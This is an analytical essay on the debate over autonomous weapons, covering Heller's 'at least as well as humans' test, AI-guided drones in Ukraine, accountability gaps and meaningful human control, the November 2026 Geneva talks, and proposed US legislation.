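In *Robots and Respect* (2016), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that the case for letting machines choose targets in restricted settings is stronger than critics usually admit. He also found the theory behind the moral objection weaker than some critics had claimed, but still strong enough to justify a ban.

### Heller and his critics

The same disagreement came up again in May 2025, when the Harvard National Security Journal published a symposium on an article by Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law in Copenhagen. Heller had predicted that war fought with machines would eventually be more humane than war fought by soldiers. In his reply to critics, *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, he proposed a stricter test than anything in the op-eds. An army may use an autonomous weapon in a given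 situation only if the weapon can comply with the laws of war there at least as well as human soldiers would, and the state that wants to use it must prove this. He thought machines might pass the test in the air and at sea in the near future, but that in close fighting in dense cities this might take decades or never happen.

Schwarz and Renic criticized Heller's evidence. The object-recognition accuracy he cited, 94.78 percent, came from a company's own material, and the "nearly 95%" certainty he cited for a weapon detector came from a promotional video for a product meant for shopping malls and hotels. Such figures would be worrying even if they held up in war. Suppose a detector is right 95 percent of the time about both armed and unarmed people, and scans a crowd of 1,000 in which ten are armed. It will flag nine or ten armed people and about 50 unarmed ones, so about five out of every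 six people it flags will be unarmed.

Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, objected to comparing humans with machines. She argued that many states are combining the two in practice, and that nobody has good statistics on how often human soldiers pick the wrong target. Heller called the lack of statistics a legitimate concern, but replied that psychologists have shown how badly fear, fatigue and bias affect human judgement. He argued that armies can retrain software far more easily than they can remove fear from soldiers.

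Schwarz and Renic called the belief that machines will one day behave better in battle "an article of faith". Heller replied that it was a prediction that could turn out false, and that he would join the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots if it did. He asked what the moral objection would be if machines did kill fewer civilians. Schwarz and Renic object that a machine can't grasp what killing means, and that counting deaths leaves this out. More data could settle whether machines perform better, but it wouldn't give someone who holds this view a reason to change their mind.

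### Evidence from Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine both now use drones with artificial intelligence, and Volodymyr Zelenskyy has warned that AI could be leading battlefield decisions as soon as next year, Kakissis reports in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). A large part of the appeal is that a drone able to finish its attack alone doesn't need a radio link that the enemy can jam. In LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* ("Development can no longer be stopped", 2026), Maksym Savanevskyi explains why jamming may become less effective against such drones and discusses using dummy targets against them.

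Much of this is guidance for the last stretch of the flight, after a pilot has picked the target. Like the guided bombs, it may make drones hit more often, but it doesn't choose the target. Some systems go further. Martyshchenko, in *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, hit it, and no operator"), quotes an admirer of the technology who says the software can detect a target from a kilometre away, when the person may not see it. If the person can't see the target, they can't check whether it is a civilian.

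The most detailed case is a Russian attack on 6 July 2026. A small winged drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall, and the debris killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage of this drone and several others, and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), citing The New York Times. Katola (2026) reported in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* that they found an Nvidia computing module and unencrypted object-recognition software in the wreck.

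This comes from one side in the war, and it is little evidence of how well the software recognises civilians, because the drone crashed before reaching its target. It does show why Horowitz and Scharre needed the words "if used in the right way". Better sensors won't protect people at a petrol station if the attacker wants to hit petrol stations. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield pressure will end human targeting completely, and armies under that pressure may not wait for proof that the software is safer.

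To test the claim in the Times, researchers would have to compare how often autonomous and human-piloted drones hit civilians when attacking similar targets in similar places. They can't calculate those rates from a few wrecks, because investigators don't know how many other attacks there were or whom they hit. The armies that launch the drones are better able to count both, and under Heller's test they would have to produce the comparison before using the weapons.

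## Who is responsible when an autonomous weapon kills, and are rules enough without a ban?

Horowitz and Scharre thought serious problems would remain even if an army made that comparison and found that its machines killed fewer civilians. They wrote in The New York Times that weapons that hit only the right targets would still raise questions of safety, responsibility and control.

### Brittle machines and a "flash war"

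An autopilot is reliable because it follows its programming exactly every time. For the same reason, it may do something absurd in a situation its programmers never thought of. Horowitz and Scharre call such systems "brittle". In Defense One they ask readers to imagine self-driving cars that cut road deaths by 90 percent, but where a human driver could easily have prevented the remaining deaths. A weapon could likewise do better than soldiers on average and still make mistakes no soldier would make.

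They add that a weapon might work perfectly 99.99 percent of the time and fail very badly the rest of the time. How bad that is depends on whether many weapons fail at once. Suppose an army launches 1,000 weapons, each with a one in 10,000 chance of attacking the wrong thing. The expected number of failures is 0.1, whether or not the weapons fail independently. If they do, the army will almost never see ten failures at once. But if they all run the same software and meet the same unforeseen condition, there may be a one in 10,000 chance that all 1,000 fail. Soldiers make mistakes too, but a thousand of them rarely make the same one at the same time.

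Horowitz and Scharre feared a "flash war", in which a chance encounter between two armies' autonomous weapons might escalate before people could intervene. Something similar happened in the stock market on 6 May 2010, when an automated trade interacted with high-frequency trading programs and the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10 percent of its value in minutes. Rival armies are unlikely to show each other their algorithms, so nobody can test in advance how one side's weapons will react to the other's. Horowitz and Scharre had no military case to cite and said only that a flash war could happen.

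After the crash, regulators introduced circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices plunge. Horowitz and Scharre propose "human circuit breakers", people who can stop a weapon that starts to fail. The analogy is weaker here, because a regulator can halt trading for everyone, but an officer can stop only their own army's weapons, not the enemy's. The officer must also be able to reach the weapon. Horowitz and Scharre accept that armies may want autonomy where radio links fail, and that a software "kill switch" works only while the link is up. A human circuit breaker therefore suits a missile battery with a crew beside it much better than a drone out of contact.

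### The Patriot shootdowns

Their real example is Patriot, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, including the British fighter already mentioned. In the Times they say that nobody ultimately had to answer for the deaths, and they blame this partly on poor training, a complicated design and unforeseen conditions. In Defense One they warn that a malfunctioning or hacked weapon beyond its crew's control could keep attacking until it ran out of ammunition.

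The Patriot case is the only real one in the op-eds where nobody answered for the deaths, and it involved a weapon that neither side wanted to prohibit. It fits poorly with an earlier passage in the Times article, where Horowitz and Scharre write that armies have used automated missile defences, which include Patriot, "without controversy for decades". It is also awkward for the campaigners, since Mary Wareham said that their ban would not cover Patriot.

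### Accountability and responsibility

Horowitz and Scharre distinguish "accountability", which concerns whom to blame after an accident, from "responsibility", which concerns whether any person is clearly doing the killing. A fighter pilot who launches a missile today knows that she is responsible for it, even though she often can't call it back. If the attack was illegal, investigators ask whether the missile malfunctioned unpredictably or did something she should have foreseen. Horowitz and Scharre use the term "responsibility vacuum" for the danger that an autonomous weapon may be so complex that its operator doesn't know what it will do, or that the operator may come to feel that the weapon is doing the killing.

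In Defense One, Horowitz and Scharre say that lawmakers could, at least in theory, solve the accountability problem by deciding who answers for what. They are more troubled that the person responsible might be an engineer, because soldiers are supposed to be the experts in decisions about force. But they don't keep accountability separate from responsibility. The lack of anyone to blame for the Patriot deaths is a failure of accountability by their own definition, and they offer no evidence about whether the crews felt responsible. They do mention that drone pilots don't seem morally detached from war, but drone pilots choose their targets, so we can infer little from this about people who don't.

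The two articles also seem to disagree about the operator's responsibility. In Defense One, Horowitz and Scharre write that a fighter who uses an autonomous weapon is responsible for putting it into operation but no longer for each target, and that the engineers and programmers are responsible for how it selects targets. They compare the fighter to a passenger in a car without a steering wheel, who decides whether to get in and is then "along for the ride". Six weeks later, in the Times, they write that autonomous systems are machines that people operate, and that the operator must still ensure that her actions are lawful.

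These statements are compatible if the operator's role is to launch the weapon. She has to judge whether it is lawful to release this weapon, in this place and for this long, given what she knows about it, but she doesn't have to choose each target. In their March 2015 primer on meaningful human control, Horowitz and Scharre describe ordinary attacks in much the same way. Lawyers, staff and commanders may approve a target that a pilot then bombs, and each is responsible for their own part.

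But in the bombing raid, somebody chose the building. The engineers behind an autonomous weapon wrote its targeting criteria perhaps years before its use, without knowing where an army would use it or who would be nearby. They can answer for bad criteria, but they can't weigh the value of a particular attack against the civilians it may kill, as the laws of war require. The operator can't either if she doesn't know what the weapon will find. In the Times, Horowitz and Scharre concede that it would be hard to blame an engineer for behaviour that even the designers couldn't have anticipated. So the weapon may kill the wrong people in an attack that nobody judged, even though everyone did their part properly.

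The operator could close this gap by launching only if she knows enough to judge in advance anything the weapon might attack. The Times article comes close to requiring this. Horowitz and Scharre want armies to ensure that operators are confident of acting lawfully, given what they know about the weapon, the target and the context. They add that armies "cannot have weapons that are intrinsically uncontrollable or wildly unpredictable". Taken seriously, this rule would forbid sending a self-targeting weapon to search for targets over a crowded city for hours if nobody could predict what it would attack. Horowitz and Scharre opposed a general ban on autonomous weapons, but their rule would prohibit some of them.

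### What they offered instead

The primer turns this into standards. It takes the phrase "meaningful human control" from Article 36, a British campaign group, and starts with a thought experiment that campaigners had used. A person sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light comes on, and each press fires a weapon. A human fires every shot but has no idea what is happening. Horowitz and Scharre then look at how soldiers, pilots and ships' crews use weapons today, and conclude that meaningful control has three parts:

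- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful.
- Designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and the army has trained the people who use it.

Horowitz and Scharre drew these standards from existing practice, so existing weapons pass almost automatically. They list supervised missile defences as an example of meaningful control, but in a footnote they cite the Patriot shootdowns as a case of the accountability gap. Both can be right if the standards apply to how an army uses a weapon as well as to its design, since a badly trained Patriot crew would fail the third standard.

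Horowitz and Scharre left open the level at which people must have control. A general who sets the rules of engagement has some control, and so do the officer who orders an attack and the designer of the weapon. Article 36 wanted control over each attack but allowed that one attack could include several targets, and Horowitz and Scharre asked whether that was the right level. The question matters a great deal for a weapon that searches for hours, because an army could call the whole flight a single attack.

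More generally, the op-eds recommend that a weapon have enough autonomy to complete its approved mission "and nothing more", and that people and machines share decisions, as in "centaur chess", where a player and a computer work as a team. Chess is an odd model because its rules never change, while the op-eds' main reason for keeping people involved is that war produces situations nobody programmed for.

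They did not ask governments to make any of this binding. CNAS (2015) told delegates at the April meeting in Geneva that it was describing how people control weapons now, and took no position on whether the CCW should adopt meaningful human control. In *Autonomous Weapons at the UN*, Horowitz, Scharre and Sayler asked for more study of strategic stability, perhaps in a working group.

### Human Rights Watch's case for a ban

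Five days before the Defense One article, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic argued in *Mind the Gap* (2015) that the same problem justified a ban. The report considers everyone a court might try. A crime requires a wrongful act and a guilty state of mind. A robot could shoot a surrendering soldier but could not intend to, so it would commit no crime. Its commander would be directly guilty only if they deployed it to commit a crime.

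International law also punishes commanders who fail to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates, if they had effective control and knew, or had reason to know, what was happening. Human Rights Watch thinks this would rarely work for autonomous weapons, because there would be no underlying crime, the robot might act too fast for anyone to stop it, and punishing it would be pointless. Victims would also find it hard to sue, because American law protects the armed forces from claims over combat and acts abroad, and contractors from claims over weapons built to government specifications.

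The argument about subordinates treats the robot as a kind of soldier, which Horowitz and Scharre reject. Human Rights Watch replies that little changes if the robot is a tool, because its operator probably wouldn't have foreseen the deaths. But this is also true of ordinary weapons. A gunner whose shell goes astray through an unforeseeable fault is not a war criminal. Autonomous weapons would be worse if such surprises became common, or if commanders used them to avoid knowing what would happen. Human Rights Watch accepts that a commander could be liable if deciding to deploy the robot amounted to intending to attack indiscriminately. Releasing a weapon into a busy town with no idea whom it will attack might qualify. It also accepts that holding the state responsible would be relatively easy, so the gap it describes is in punishing individuals.

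Human Rights Watch agrees with Horowitz and Scharre about much of this. The commander in *Mind the Gap* is responsible at most for deploying the robot, and the fighter in Defense One is in the same position. Neither side thinks a machine can be blamed, and the primer calls the accountability gap the chief reason people want meaningful human control.

Human Rights Watch disagrees with Horowitz and Scharre about whether armies would follow rules. Its best evidence is the history of cluster munitions. Before the 2008 treaty against these weapons, their defenders often said that an army could lawfully drop them on a military target in an empty desert. Even generally responsible armies went on to use them widely in populated areas. This is a good reply to Horowitz and Scharre's phrase "if used in the right way". Human Rights Watch also argues that a ban would be easier to enforce than rules and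 would stigmatise autonomous weapons even in countries that didn't sign. That looks optimistic, since the United States, Russia and Ukraine never joined the cluster munitions treaty, and both Russian and Ukrainian forces have used the munitions in Ukraine.

### Geneva in November 2026

In 2019 the CCW states endorsed the shared part of this argument, the principle that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use lethal force. Amoroso and Tamburrini write in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that this is "exactly where the international consensus stops".

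The states met again in November 2026 to decide what to do next. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) had warned that a failure to act would leave civilians dangerously exposed. Løvold (2026), a supporter of binding rules, gives the fullest account of the meeting in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. A clear majority wanted to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, but the conference needed consensus. By the final Friday, negotiators were considering a non-binding deal, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). At about two the next morning, they had a draft to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" in the draft,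 and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

The 128 member states now have two years to develop an instrument, but they have not settled its legal force. According to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), the conference president, Julien Thoni, said the states should work out which weapons international law can forbid and which they can regulate. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

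By then most governments, like the campaign itself, were prepared to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. The dispute was over whether the rules would be binding. Horowitz still thinks vocabulary is part of the problem. In October, he and Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown researcher, noted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* that the Geneva experts had only recently agreed on how to characterise these weapons and still had no definition. The lack of a definition may have slowed the talks, but Russia's objection to the word "negotiate" did not come from a misunderstanding about definitions.

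### Horowitz after the Pentagon

Horowitz oversaw the office that revised the American rules, Directive 3000.09, in 2023. In March 2026 he told Schneider, in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, that the directive governs how the Pentagon develops and fields weapons. He said a wider body of law and policy keeps people involved in decisions on the battlefield, and that it requires human responsibility for a bow and arrow as much as for an autonomous weapon.

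In 2015 Horowitz and Scharre asked whether someone who launched an autonomous weapon could deny responsibility for what it hit. Horowitz now assumes that a person is always responsible. He told Schneider that even a rogue drone swarm would need a human to activate it, and that this human would be accountable. The law may well say so, but under the same principle nobody answered for the deaths in the Patriot shootdowns. Horowitz is also less worried about the swarm itself, at least for the United States, because armies are conservative about weapons and test them. Testing is a weaker safeguard against a flash war, because an army can't test its weapons against the enemy's software.

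Schneider asked how much the rules are worth if a defence secretary tells commanders to kill everyone on a boat. Horowitz replied that the issue would be whether the Pentagon follows the law, and had nothing to do with AI. That is true, but a policy of rules without a ban relies on the Pentagon following the law. Human Rights Watch had warned that even countries that usually follow the law might be tempted to break the rules in the heat of battle.

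Horowitz now worries more about senior leaders who trust AI advice too much. Systems such as Maven can recommend courses of action to commanders, and the training and procedures that restrain troops in the field don't necessarily apply to senior leaders. A leader who approves whatever the software suggests uses little more judgment than a person who presses a button when a light comes on. A ban on autonomous weapons would not help, because the software is not a weapon.

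In the October article, Horowitz and Kahn argue that autonomy is a spectrum and that people should ask how autonomous a weapon is. Scharre had drawn a firmer line a decade earlier. Scharre and Sayler (2016) distinguish autonomous weapons from existing ones by their freedom to select targets over a wide area. A spectrum may describe the technology better, but officials need a cut-off to decide which weapons get extra review. The revised directive still uses one.

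### Two proposals in Congress

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write into law much of what Horowitz and Scharre had recommended. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), autonomous weapons would need human supervision, a way to intervene or stop them, and fail-safes for manual control. The Pentagon would have to record how the weapons select targets and keep a database of failures and near misses. These records would help with a problem Human Rights Watch had raised, which is that operators and programmers could each blame the other. The bill would also make the directive's review process a legal requirement and give the Pentagon's testing office more to check, although the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

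The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons. Horowitz and Kahn complained that the draft bill contained dozens of pages of "micro-level regulation". The bill's fate was still undecided in October, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include strong safeguards in it.

A bipartisan House proposal, the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, would require meaningful human control, according to a supportive column, the Washington Examiner's *Should a robot decide who dies on the battlefield?* (2026). This is stricter than the directive, which asks only for "appropriate levels of human judgment". For five years, the military would also have to verify targets proposed by AI against a source that doesn't use AI. Read strictly, this would amount to a temporary ban on letting a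 drone pick its own target after losing radio contact, because nobody could make the check. That is one of the uses of autonomy that jamming makes most attractive.

The Russian state news agency Sputnik, citing Axios, described a bill with the same five-year rule and an exemption for missile defence that would cover the Patriot system.
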